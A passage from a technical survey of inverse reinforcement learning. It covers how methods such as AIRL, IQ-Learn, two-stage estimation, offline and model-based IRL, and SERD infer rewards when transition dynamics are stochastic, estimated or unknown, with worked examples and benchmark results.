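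where π is the learner's current policy, which it knows, and f is a function to be learned. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now that requires f = log π(a|s). An action that the demonstrator takes 90% of the time gets −0.11, and one taken 10% of the time gets −2.30.

This function is a valid reward, but not a useful one. It belongs to the family of rewards that fit a single policy, with the free values v(s) all set to zero, and it rewards the learner for doing whatever the demonstrator did. It stops working when the dynamics change. AIRL therefore splits f into two learned parts:

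f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The second part is a shaping term that can absorb the long-term value of each state, and g is the reward to keep. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft Bellman equations give log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). The two expressions have the same form. Fu and colleagues proved that, in this case, g equals r and h equals V, up to constants.

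The proof has four conditions. The true reward must depend on the state alone, each action must have only one possible result in a given state, and training must reach the best f. The fourth condition, decomposability, requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. This condition fails in a world where every move leads from day to night or from night to day, because no state can lead to both a day state and a night state. The learner then can't tell whether the demonstrator prefers days to nights, since the demonstrator can never choose between them.

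When Fu and colleagues changed the environment after training, the split made a large difference. After they moved the opening in a maze wall from one side to the other, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led a new policy to the goal. They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's old policy.

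Restricting g to states lowered AIRL's score on a running task from 1,840 to 892 when the environment did not change. Recent work still relies on state-only rewards. *ARM-IRL* (2025), which uses IRL to derive a measure of resilience, cites them as the reason AIRL can outperform GAIL, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result that AIRL identifies them up to a constant.

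### AIRL when outcomes involve chance

Suppose a walker on an icy hill can take a path or go straight down, and ends up either at a hut or in a ditch. The path leads to the hut 90% of the time and the direct route 50% of the time. The hut is worth 5 after discounting, the ditch is worth 0, and there are no other rewards. The Q-values are 4.5 for the path and 2.5 for the direct route, so under soft choice the walker takes the path 88% of the time, and the value of the starting point is 4.63.

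For AIRL's discriminator to work, f should be log 0.88 = −0.13 for the path and log 0.12 = −2.13 for the direct route, wherever the walker ends up. But when g depends only on the state, f depends only on where the walker starts and finishes, so no choice of g and h can give the two routes different values when both end at the hut.

The true reward and values do not solve this. They give f = 5 − 4.63 = 0.37 for any trip that reaches the hut and f = −4.63 for any trip that ends in the ditch. Over many trips by the path, f averages −0.13, as it should. But the discriminator classifies each trip separately, and f for a single trip depends on luck as well as on the choice of route. So even if the learner already behaves exactly like the walker, the discriminator gives only a 1% probability that a fall from the path belongs to the walker, when the correct probability is 50%.

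Training would therefore move g and h away from the truth. With the learner's policy held equal to the walker's, the best-fitting f puts the hut only 0.66 above the ditch, instead of 5. A policy trained on that f would take the path 57% of the time, so a learner that started with the correct behaviour would not keep it. Letting g depend on the action removes the misfit, but g then becomes log π(a|s) again, plus a constant, and so rewards the learner for copying the walker.

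Fu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments f is only a "single-sample estimate" of the right quantity. The harm this does will vary. AIRL still recovered the reward in one 16-state test with randomly generated transition tables, which normally make outcomes uncertain.

### Averaging over an estimated transition model

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, addressed the problem by estimating the transition model after all. They replace the value of the one state that happened to follow with an average over the states that could have followed:

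f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s')] − φ(s)

Here φ plays the role of h, and an estimated transition model supplies the probabilities of s'. On the icy hill, with the correct probabilities and values, f becomes 0.9 × 5 − 4.63 = −0.13 for the path and 0.5 × 5 − 4.63 = −2.13 for the direct route, which are the values the discriminator needs. But R may now depend on the action, so many combinations of R and φ give the same f, and the method does not recover AIRL's guarantee of finding the true reward.

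The learner trains an ensemble of neural networks on its own experience to predict the next state. It uses them both to average φ and to generate imagined four-step trajectories, which make up a growing share of the policy's training data.

Zhan and colleagues also derive bounds on the damage from errors in the model. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the true and estimated next-state probabilities, |S| the number of states and R_max the largest absolute reward. For every reward that fits the demonstrator under the true dynamics, some reward that fits under the estimated dynamics differs from it by at most

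γ|S|εR_max / (1 − γ),

and the values of the best policies in the true and estimated decision processes differ by at most

εR_max(γ + (1 + γ)|S|) / (1 − γ)².

Both bounds shrink to zero with ε, but they are very loose. With 100 states, a discount of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, the reward could be wrong by 9 and the value by 191, although total rewards can only range from −10 to 10. In the continuous tasks that Zhan and colleagues tested, the number of states is infinite, so the bounds give no limit. The first bound does not need the factor |S|, because the differences in probability over all next states add up to at most 2ε. Without that factor, the bound is 2γεR_max/(1 − γ), or 0.18 in the example. A more serious problem is that Zhan and colleagues assume a limit on the model's average error over the states in the data, but apply it to every state and action in the proof.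 The model could be far worse in states the learner has rarely visited.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhan and colleagues added random noise to five simulated control tasks and compared their method with GAIL, AIRL and discriminator actor-critic (DAC), an adversarial method that reuses old experience. On the three harder tasks, GAIL and AIRL had 10 million steps in the environment, while DAC and their method had 1 million.

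| Noisy task | Demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Walker | 10 | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 3,269 | 1,431 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |

The new method's advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. With 1,000 demonstrations, DAC did slightly better than the new method on the walker. Without noise, DAC also beat it on the half-cheetah by 10,102 to 6,510, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned model. On noisy Hopper, switching off the imagined trajectories reduced the new method's score only from 2,799 to 2,695, still well above DAC's 2,007, so the improvement there did not come mainly from extra training data.

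All these scores measure how well the final policy performs in the environment where it trained. They are good evidence that averaging over outcomes helps a learner imitate in noisy conditions. Nobody tested the learned rewards in an environment with different dynamics, as Fu and colleagues did with the disabled ant, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the rewards are right.

### Reading a reward off a Q-function

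Adversarial training is often unstable, because the discriminator and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced both with a single Q-function. Under soft choice, Q determines the policy, since π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) and V is the soft maximum of Q. It also determines the reward, once the transitions are given:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]

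In the version that uses demonstrations alone, the learner adjusts Q to minimise

−mean of [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) × mean of [Q(s,a) − γV(s')]²,

taking both means over the demonstrated steps, with the recorded next state standing in for the average over s'. The first bracket is log π(a|s), so the first term makes the demonstrated actions more probable, just as simple copying would. The second term penalises large implied rewards, with α setting the strength of the penalty. It connects each state to the one that followed and so brings in some information about the dynamics.

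IQ-Learn imitates very well. With a single demonstration and access to the simulator, it scored 5,227 on the humanoid task, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, its implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

However, recovering a reward from Q requires the transitions. On the icy hill, the path has a Q-value of 4.5 and leads to the hut 90% of the time, so its own reward is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, which is correct. A learner that estimates this probability as 80% gets 4.5 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.5 and wrongly infers that the walker enjoys the path. A learner that uses a single recorded trip gets 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 if the walker arrived safely. If the walker fell into the ditch, it gets 4.5 − 0 = 4.5, which would imply that the walker likes falling. These single-trip estimates average to 0 only over many trips.

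Garg and colleagues say that the next state can come from the environment or from a dynamics model, and they list the recovered rewards' dependence on the dynamics as a limitation. The high correlation on Hopper was measured in the environment where the learner trained. If the hill thaws, the old Q-function still reflects the old chance of falling, and the learner has to use the old transition probabilities to remove that effect before it can plan with the new ones.

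### The cost of access to the environment

Model-free methods work without a known transition model, but they assume that the learner can try actions freely or already has data from enough past actions. GAIL needs few demonstrations, but Ho and Ermon report that it took about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward. Zhan and colleagues allowed GAIL and AIRL 10 million steps. A robot that takes 20 actions a second would need almost six days of continuous operation to complete that many, and someone would have to stand it up after every fall.

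Early in training, the learner's actions are also close to random. The random driver that supplied extra trajectories for relative entropy IRL lost a point whenever it left the simulated track, but a real car would crash. A learner that recommends drug doses cannot try random ones to find out how patients respond. Trials can also change the people involved, so the learner may not be able to try again from the same starting state.

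The usual answer is to train in a simulator, as in all the tests of GAIL, AIRL, IQ-Learn and Zhan and colleagues' method described above. But a simulator is a transition model written by someone. The learner never uses its equations directly, but any mistake in them affects the inferred reward just as it would if the learner had planned with them.

Even unrestricted access to the real environment would not reveal what the demonstrator believes. A model-free method learns only from real outcomes and does not represent the demonstrator's false beliefs separately, so it interprets every choice as though the demonstrator knew the real dynamics. When experiments are too dangerous or expensive and no good simulator exists, the learner has only records of past transitions.

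## Learning the transition model first and the reward second

A learner that has only records of past transitions can first fit a transition model to them, then hold that model fixed and infer the reward as though the dynamics were known. This procedure is called two-stage estimation, and economists were using it more than ten years before Russell proposed the IRL problem.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

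In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, John Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. Replacing an engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to maintain and may break down on the road. Rust wanted to find the costs that best explained when Zurcher replaced engines.

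The state was the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. Rust first used the odometer records to estimate how often a bus moved up by zero, one or two steps in a month. That gave him a transition model without assuming anything about what Zurcher wanted. He then guessed the costs, solved the soft Bellman equations with the fixed transition model, computed the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions, and adjusted the costs to make those decisions more probable.

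The split is possible because the reward appears only in the action term of the log probability, so the learner can fit P using the transition term alone. The action term also depends on P, so two-stage estimation ignores any information the choices might contain about the dynamics. Rust recovered some of this information in a last step that maximised both terms together, a simple form of joint estimation.

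The bus problem suits the method unusually well. A new engine starts at zero miles on any bus, and Rust assumed that monthly mileage does not depend on the engine's age. He could therefore predict the effect of either decision at any mileage, even one where Zurcher had never made that decision. He could also reasonably assume that Zurcher, an experienced manager, knew how far the buses usually travelled.

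### What the rejected actions would have done

Most records leave out much of what the learner needs. Ng and Russell's condition compares the demonstrator's action with every alternative in the same state, but a skilled demonstrator rarely takes the alternatives. Recordings of good drivers rarely show what happens when someone turns sharply on ice, but the learner needs that information to explain why good drivers slow down.

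Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, proved that if some actions never appear in the records, even unlimited records of the same kind are not enough to determine which rewards make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. They therefore propose estimating two other sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the behaviour optimal whatever the unrecorded actions do, and the super-feasible set contains those that make it optimal for at least one possible effect of those actions.

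Suppose an optimal traveller always takes a sure road worth 1. A shortcut leads either to a goal G or to a place worth 0, and nobody has recorded an attempt at it. If the shortcut works 30% of the time, the traveller's choice is consistent with any value of G up to 3.33, but the learner does not know the success rate. Values up to 1 fit whatever the rate is, so they are in the sub-feasible set. Any higher value also fits if the rate is low enough, so the super-feasible set has no upper limit.

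Lazzati and colleagues proved that these are the tightest such sets the data can determine. A reward from the sub-feasible set is certain to explain the behaviour, but it may not be the true reward. If G is worth 2 to the traveller, the true reward is outside that set, and a learner restricted to it will undervalue G.

### Pessimism

A neural network trained on recorded transitions will predict an outcome even for an action that nobody has tried. Some of these predictions will be far too favourable, and a planner that maximises reward will tend to choose the actions they favour. Research on offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset with recorded rewards, addresses this problem with pessimism.

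*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the estimated uncertainty is high. The planner can still enter an unfamiliar region if the expected reward outweighs the penalty. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) instead sets a threshold for how much the networks can disagree about an action. If they exceed it, the model sends the agent to a state where the episode ends with a very low reward.

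In offline IRL, the learner also uses planning to infer the reward, so a penalty affects both how the learner acts and what it infers the demonstrator wanted.

### A world model with an uncertainty penalty

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies MOPO's idea to IRL. The learner has expert demonstrations and a separate, more varied set of transitions. In the first stage, it trains an ensemble of networks on the transitions. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it. The penalty U(s,a) is minus the largest spread any network predicts.

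In the second stage, the learner looks for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable under soft choice, with values computed in the penalised model:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

The learned model supplies the probabilities of s'. Solving this equation for every candidate reward would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between two small updates. It first improves the policy slightly for the current reward, using only the learned model. It then compares an expert trajectory with one the policy generates in the model, and changes the reward to favour the expert's trajectory.

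Zeng and colleagues proved that the policy keeps up with the changing reward and that the reward settles, with average errors that shrink as one over the square root of the number of rounds, apart from any error in estimating Q. For finite problems with a weighted-sum reward, they also bound the number of transitions that the learner needs. Let Ω be the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits and S_E the set of states it visits. With probability 1 − δ, the learned reward has a log likelihood within ε of the best possible if the number of transitions is at least of order

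|Ω| × |S_E| × ln(|Ω|/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²),

with enough of them for every pair in Ω. The researchers emphasise that the data need to cover only the region the expert visits.

That helps value learning less than it seems to. Under soft choice, the expert takes every action with some probability, so Ω includes every action in every state the expert can reach. The model's errors also count in proportion to how often the expert takes each action. An error about a rarely chosen action hardly changes the likelihood, but it can greatly change the inferred reward, as the shortcut and pit example showed.

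The guarantee also compares the learned reward with the reward that best explains the expert's behaviour in the learned, penalised model. That reward may differ from the true one, because the learner assumes the expert shares its uncertainty. Suppose a traveller who knows the routes well takes the sure road, worth 1, 90% of the time, and the learned model correctly gives the shortcut a 50% chance of reaching G. Under soft choice, the shortcut's Q-value is −1.2, so G must be worth −2.4. If the learner adds a penalty of −2 to the shortcut because the records contain few attempts at it, it concludes that G is worth 1.6. It has attributed the traveller's avoidance of the shortcut to uncertainty instead of a dislike of G.

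This penalty can also be large where data are plentiful, because a wide predicted spread may come from true randomness in the outcome, which more data will not reduce.

### Benchmark results and CLARE

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also uses a learned model and a mixture of expert and other data, but it builds the caution into the reward. Its update raises the reward for state-action pairs in the expert's data and, with adjustable weights that depend on the model's uncertainty, for pairs in the other data. It lowers the reward for pairs that the current policy visits in the learned model. The resulting policy stays close to recorded behaviour, where the model is more reliable, even if some of that behaviour is mediocre.

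Zeng and colleagues compared their method with CLARE on three simulated robots, using 5,000 expert demonstrations. The transition data came from "medium" policies or from a mixture of medium and expert ones. They also tested plain copying of actions and an algorithm called ValueDICE, two imitation methods that used only the demonstrations.

| Robot | Transition data | Expert | Zeng and colleagues | CLARE | Copying | ValueDICE |
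|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 3,512 | 2,453 | 3,015 | 2,801 | 3,073 |
| Hopper | Medium and expert | 3,512 | 3,347 | 3,350 | 2,801 | 3,073 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 12,175 | 7,641 | 841 | 4,472 | 1,125 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium and expert | 12,175 | 11,231 | 623 | 4,472 | 1,125 |
| Walker | Medium | 5,384 | 3,989 | 237 | 2,329 | 3,191 |
| Walker | Medium and expert | 5,384 | 4,201 | 960 | 2,329 | 3,191 |

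Results were similar on a third dataset, recorded while a medium policy was still training. Of all nine combinations, the new method was best in six and lost in the three with the hopper, sometimes only narrowly. It did best when the transition data included expert behaviour, as the theory predicts.

Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's low scores to its weighting of the data. They argue that when expert data are scarce, CLARE imitates the mixture of all the data. If a dataset held 5,000 expert steps and 995,000 others, for example, equal weights would give the expert steps only 0.5% of the total weight. But Zeng and colleagues have a competing method, and their explanation fits the hopper results poorly, since CLARE came close to the expert there with the same kinds of data.

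The researchers also used the reward learned from one dataset to score the transitions in another, then ran MOPO on the scored data. This performed about as well as running IRL directly on the second dataset, which shows that the reward is useful beyond the data that produced it. However, the robots' physics stayed the same, so the test could not detect whether the reward had absorbed errors about the dynamics.

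### How many transitions are enough

The number of samples a learner needs depends on how it obtains them. In the bounds below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. All the bounds assume finitely many states and actions.

The easiest case is a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample outcome for any state and action on request. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume one, together with an expert who acts optimally and whose policy the learner knows. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may depend on the state, action and step. To estimate the whole set of feasible rewards, with every reward accurate to within ε, any algorithm needs a number of samples of order

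H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

in the worst case. If the dynamics stay the same from step to step, H² replaces H³. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

The lower and upper bounds grow in the same way but give very different practical sample budgets. For a problem with 25 states, four actions, fixed dynamics, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and a 1 in 32 chance of failure, the lower bound is about 53,000 samples and the upper bound is over ten billion.

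The extra S inside the brackets comes from having to recover every feasible reward at once. An earlier algorithm by Metelli and other colleagues targets only a chosen reference reward, and the number of samples it needs grows linearly with S. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also covers a less demanding task, finding a single suitable reward when the learner estimates the transitions from observed trajectories. Its lower bound grows as S log S.

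Metelli and colleagues show that a small error in the transition model changes the feasible set only slightly if rewards can depend on the action and the step. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's worst-case results because the learner must still choose a reward from the set. The guarantee can fail under common restrictions on the reward. Suppose an expert chooses a gamble that leads to a good state 50.1% of the time over a fair coin toss between the same two states. If the learner estimates the gamble's chance as 49.9% and allows rewards to depend only on the state, it must conclude that the expert likes the other state at least as much. With action-dependent rewards, it could instead infer that the expert slightly likes the gamble itself. Restricting rewards to depend only on the state helps to identify them when the dynamics are known, but it can make the inference sensitive to small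 errors in estimated dynamics.

### Exploring and using fixed data

A real robot must reach a state before it can observe what an action does there. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent standing where four paths meet. A person who prefers treasure to a carrot may still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The agent must explore the paths to interpret the advice.

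Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an estimate of how uncertain the reward is for each state and action, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. A greedy version plans as though this uncertainty were a reward, and so heads for the least familiar places. The full version predicts how much a planned exploration would reduce the uncertainty and concentrates on policies that might still be optimal. The expert must say what to do in each state the agent reaches. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the number of samples is at most of order

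H⁵R_max²SA / ε²,

the same as the researchers' bound for uniform sampling with a generative model. Here ε limits the loss from acting on the learned reward, rather than the error in every individual reward.

In a simulated version of the four paths, the full algorithm needed 10,780 samples to bring its loss below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. Random exploration needed 17,840 and the greedy version 24,180. Uniform sampling with a generative model needed only 1,900, so having to travel to states took many more samples here, even though the worst-case bounds are equal. In a small grid, careful exploration gave no advantage, needing 48 samples against 45 for random exploration.

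Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study a fixed dataset as well as exploration. Their offline algorithm estimates the transitions and the expert's actions by counting, uses them to construct rewards that make the expert optimal, and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarely recorded actions. With high probability, each estimated reward is then never higher than the corresponding exact one. The number of episodes needed is of order

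H⁴SC* log N / ε²

for small ε. N measures how varied the candidate rewards are, and log N is at most roughly proportional to S. C* measures coverage. It averages the ratio between how often a policy of interest visits each state and action and how often the data do. If the data contain each step of a deterministic policy a tenth as often as the policy takes it, C* is at most 10. If the policy takes a step that the data never contain, C* is infinite. When the agent can explore for itself, A replaces C*.

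Apart from log N, the offline rate resembles the rate for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting. This claim is about the number of samples, not about whether the learner can tell which feasible reward is the person's. Their result about acting on an estimated reward assumes that the learner finds a good policy for that reward in the real environment. A learner with only a fixed dataset has to plan in its estimated model, which adds another error.

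Lazzati and colleagues give a similar bound for their sub-feasible and super-feasible sets. The number of trajectories needed in the varied dataset grows as 1/ε², but the number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on ε. Their expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, so one visit reveals it. The learner only needs enough expert trajectories to see every state the expert visits. If the rarest of these states appears in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing it. The varied data must also include the expert's actions in every state the expert visits.

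The pessimistic algorithm PIRLO considers every transition model that is statistically consistent with the data, rather than a single estimate. It needs more samples, but with high probability the smaller of its two reward sets contains only feasible rewards and the larger contains every feasible reward.

### A robot that keeps updating its model

If the learner can act, it can keep updating the model after the first stage. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPAIL2, which updates its world model and its reward together while a real robot practises. The model never learns from the reward or the demonstrations, so model learning and reward learning remain separate, as in two-stage estimation. The demonstrations contain only recordings from the cameras and the robot's sensors, not the actions.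 An earlier version, described in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), relied on an approximate model supplied in advance.

MPAIL2 has six parts. An encoder compresses each observation into 512 numbers, and a dynamics network predicts how an action will change them. A reward network learns to give high scores to the changes seen in demonstrations and low scores to those in the robot's own experience. A value network estimates the rewards beyond the planning horizon, and a policy network generates candidate plans. The planner compares 512 seven-step plans at a time, refines the best over five rounds, and executes an action about ten times a second.

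The researchers trained robot arms from scratch on three tasks, with ten to fifteen demonstrations and three training runs per task. At the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the system), MPAIL2 succeeded in 100% of trials at pushing a block, 82% at picking up a block and placing it elsewhere, and 55% at putting a mug on a plate. Training on pick-and-place took under 40 minutes, including resets. Diffusion Policy, which copies demonstrated actions, succeeded in 94%, 12% and 34% of trials on the same tasks, in that order. RLPD, a reinforcement learning method that had both rewards and demonstrated actions, never succeeded. It might have succeeded with more practice or with the pretrained vision networks used in earlier studies.

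In tests of the world model's contribution to MPAIL2, removing the planner lowered success to 64%, 16% and 4%. Removing both the planner and the dynamics network lowered it to zero on every task.

The model could also be reused. After learning to push a block one way, MPAIL2 took about 20 minutes to reach 90% success at pushing it the opposite way, compared with 50 minutes to reach 88% from scratch. Transferring only the encoder and dynamics network worked about as well as transferring everything. To test the separation in simulation, Han and colleagues let errors in the reward and value networks change the encoder too. In four of five runs, the encoder then produced nearly the same output for every demonstrated state during part of training, so the reward could no longer distinguish demonstrations from practice. Average successes fell from 244 to 100.

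Performance often declined before training ended. The final success rates were 62%, 68% and 35%, and the researchers used success labels to find the best checkpoint afterwards. In simulation, the planner was much better than the policy alone early on, but by the end the planner succeeded in 34% of episodes and the policy in 63%. The system still needs people to reset the objects between episodes and restrict the robot to a safe workspace.

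These results show that a robot can quickly learn a useful model and reward on short tabletop tasks. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because success at moving a block does not show whether the reward would still be correct if the available actions or their effects changed.

### What the choices could have corrected

The separation makes some errors easier to find. The learner can test its transition model on new transitions without assuming anything about what people want. Han and colleagues did so for block pushing and found that the error in predicted rewards grew from 7% of their normal variation one step ahead to 43% seven steps ahead. Such measurements show how far ahead the model is accurate enough for planning. The separation also lets the learner replace a poor model without new demonstrations, although it must then infer the reward again.

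Learning the transition model separately also prevents a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs from distorting it, because the learner fits that model only to recorded outcomes. The learner may still misinterpret choices based on false beliefs, but it will not adopt those beliefs when it plans.

The drawback of learning the transition model first is that informative choices cannot correct it. Suppose the records contain two attempts at a shortcut, one successful, so the learner estimates its success rate at 50%. A commuter who knows the route well chooses it 70% of the time over a sure road worth 1. Under soft choice, the shortcut must be worth 1.85, so the learner infers that the goal is worth 3.7. If the commuter's choices elsewhere show that the goal is worth only about 2, the natural explanation is that the shortcut works about 92% of the time and the recorded failure was bad luck. A two-stage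 learner cannot draw this conclusion, because it fixed the success rate before it looked at the choices.

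## Estimating rewards and dynamics at the same time

Joint estimation lets the learner use choices like the commuter's to correct the transition model. The learner looks for a reward and a transition model that together make the recorded choices and outcomes most probable.

A demonstrator's choices can provide information even about an action they never take. Suppose a walker can reach a goal worth 10 by a detour of four moves or a direct route of two, with a discount of 0.9. The detour always works, so its value is 6.56. If failing is worth 0, the value of the direct route is 8.1 multiplied by its success rate. The walker takes the detour on all 20 trips. Under soft choice, the probability of 20 detours in a row is 21% if the walker thinks the direct route works half the time, and less than one in a billion if the walker thinks it works 90% of the time. A learner that knows what the goal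 is worth can conclude that the walker considers the direct route risky, although nobody has tried it. If the walker knows the area well, the route probably is risky.

The inference is harder when the reward is unknown too. *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Herman, 2020) describes a user teaching a robot to carry things to a couch. The user always steers it around a carpet that would slow it down, so the robot has no record of driving on carpet. If the robot assumes it moves equally fast everywhere, it will conclude that the user wants it to stay close to the walls and windows.

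In a smaller example, a demonstrator in state 1 can choose action a or action b, and cannot leave state 2 after reaching it. The demonstrator always chooses a, which leads to state 2 with probability 2/3. The demonstrator may want to reach state 2, with b less likely to lead there, or may want to stay in state 1, with b more likely to lead to state 2. Both explanations fit the demonstrator's choices equally well, but most people Herman informally asked assumed that the demonstrator wanted to reach state 2.

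Herman compared two-stage and joint estimation on 5,000 simulated sets of demonstrations. The two-stage learner had no record of action b, so it gave b a 50% chance of leading to state 2 and could find only the first explanation. Each run of the joint learner also returned only one explanation, but runs with different starting values found different ones, which revealed the ambiguity.

### SERD

Herman and colleagues call their method simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). It has three sets of parameters:

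- θ_R contains the weights of the features in the reward.
- θ_A describes the believed dynamics, P_A.
- θ_T describes the real dynamics, P.

The learner adjusts all three to maximise the log likelihood of the demonstrations, which, apart from a constant for the starting states, is

Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s'|s,a)], with the sum over all recorded steps.

Only the first term depends on θ_R and θ_A, and only the second depends on θ_T.

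To improve the parameters, the learner needs to know how a small change in each would affect the probability of the recorded actions. Under soft choice, the answer is

∂log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − E[∂Q(s,a')],

where ∂ denotes the rate of change with respect to one parameter and the average is over the actions a' that the policy might take in state s. A change therefore makes the recorded action more probable if it raises that action's value by more than the average.

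For a parameter of the believed dynamics, the change in Q is

∂Q(s,a) = γ Σ V(s') ∂P_A(s'|s,a) + γ Σ P_A(s'|s,a) E[∂Q(s',a')], with both sums over next states s'.

The first sum is the direct effect of moving probability from one next state to another. If two next states have values of 5 and 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, moving ten percentage points of probability from the worse state to the better one raises Q by 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27. The second sum is the same parameter's effect on the value of later actions. For a reward weight, the amount of the corresponding feature replaces the first sum.

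Herman and colleagues proved that this equation has exactly one solution, which the learner can find by starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly, as in soft value iteration. The whole algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate an initial transition model by counting the recorded transitions.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current reward and believed dynamics, and compute the policy.
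3. Solve the equation for ∂Q for every parameter.
4. Add up the effects over all the demonstrations and move the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the log likelihood.
5. Return to step 2 until the parameters settle.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation. With N parameters, |S| states and |A| actions, an exact solution takes on the order of N(|S||A|)³ operations, while one round of substitution takes N(|S||A|)². For the experiment below, with 47 parameters, 400 states and five actions, that is about 376 billion operations against 188 million. Many rounds may be necessary, because with a discount of 0.99 each round is guaranteed to shrink the error by only 1%. Starting from the previous solution reduces the number of rounds. Reddy and colleagues note that SERD suits discrete states but is intractable for continuous ones.

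### Forest and open ground

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a satellite image divided into a 20-by-20 grid. A simulated agent could move in four directions or stay in place. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to one side. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise ended in one of the other neighbouring squares or left the agent in place. The reward was higher on bright squares, which included the roads, and highest at the goal. The agent had to choose between short cuts through the forest and longer but more reliable paths around it.

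The learner was given the locations of the forest squares and the five possible outcomes, but not the outcomes' probabilities. It estimated two reward weights and 45 transition parameters, which made up a separate distribution for each direction on each terrain and one for staying.

The researchers compared SERD with two-stage maximum causal entropy IRL and with relative entropy IRL. All three started from the same count of recorded transitions, but only SERD corrected it. SERD predicted new demonstrations best, and its transition model and policy were closest to the true ones. Its advantage was largest with few demonstrations. In Herman's later analysis, the difference in predictions was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations.

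The researchers then moved the learned reward and transition model to a different satellite image and computed a new policy there. SERD again predicted the agent's behaviour best, and its advantage was significant for sets of more than 12 demonstrations. This is a better test than prediction on the original map, because the agent's route on the new map could include terrain it had rarely crossed before.

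Relative entropy IRL came last, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Herman and colleagues had to generate its extra trajectories from the estimated transition model because the learner had only expert demonstrations. They also suspect that the method's poor treatment of chance outcomes distorted its rewards.

The simulated agent made exactly the kind of soft choices that SERD assumes. Herman later collected demonstrations from people who steered a simulated robot through a crowded hallway, where simulated pedestrians kept to the right. He reports that SERD again modelled the behaviour and the dynamics better than the other two methods, in the original hallway and in a transfer task.

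### When the demonstrator is wrong

In the satellite experiment, the agent knew the real dynamics, and Herman and colleagues built this into the learner by setting θ_A equal to θ_T. This assumption let the learner use the agent's choices to improve its estimate of the real dynamics. If the two sets of parameters are separate and no prior connects them, the choices provide no information about the real effects of a forest move.

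If the demonstrator is mistaken about the dynamics, assuming that the believed and true dynamics are equal can make the estimates of both wrong. Take the earlier traveller, who thinks that a shortcut works 30% of the time when it works 80% of the time, and suppose the learner knows that the goal is worth 3.33. On 100 trips, the traveller takes the shortcut 50 times, and it works 40 times. A learner that uses one success rate to explain both the choices and the outcomes estimates it at 51%, the value that makes the whole record most probable, which is far from both the 30% the traveller believes and the true 80%.

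Two-stage estimation would at least have found the real rate. Herman acknowledges that the assumption introduces bias when it is false. He suggests estimating two separate models with a penalty for differences between them, but leaves this for future research.

### A prior for accurate beliefs

Wei and colleagues developed such a connection for larger problems. Their method, Bayesian model-based IRL (BM-IRL), estimates the reward and the believed dynamics by maximising the average of

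log π(a|s) + λ log P_A(s'|s,a)

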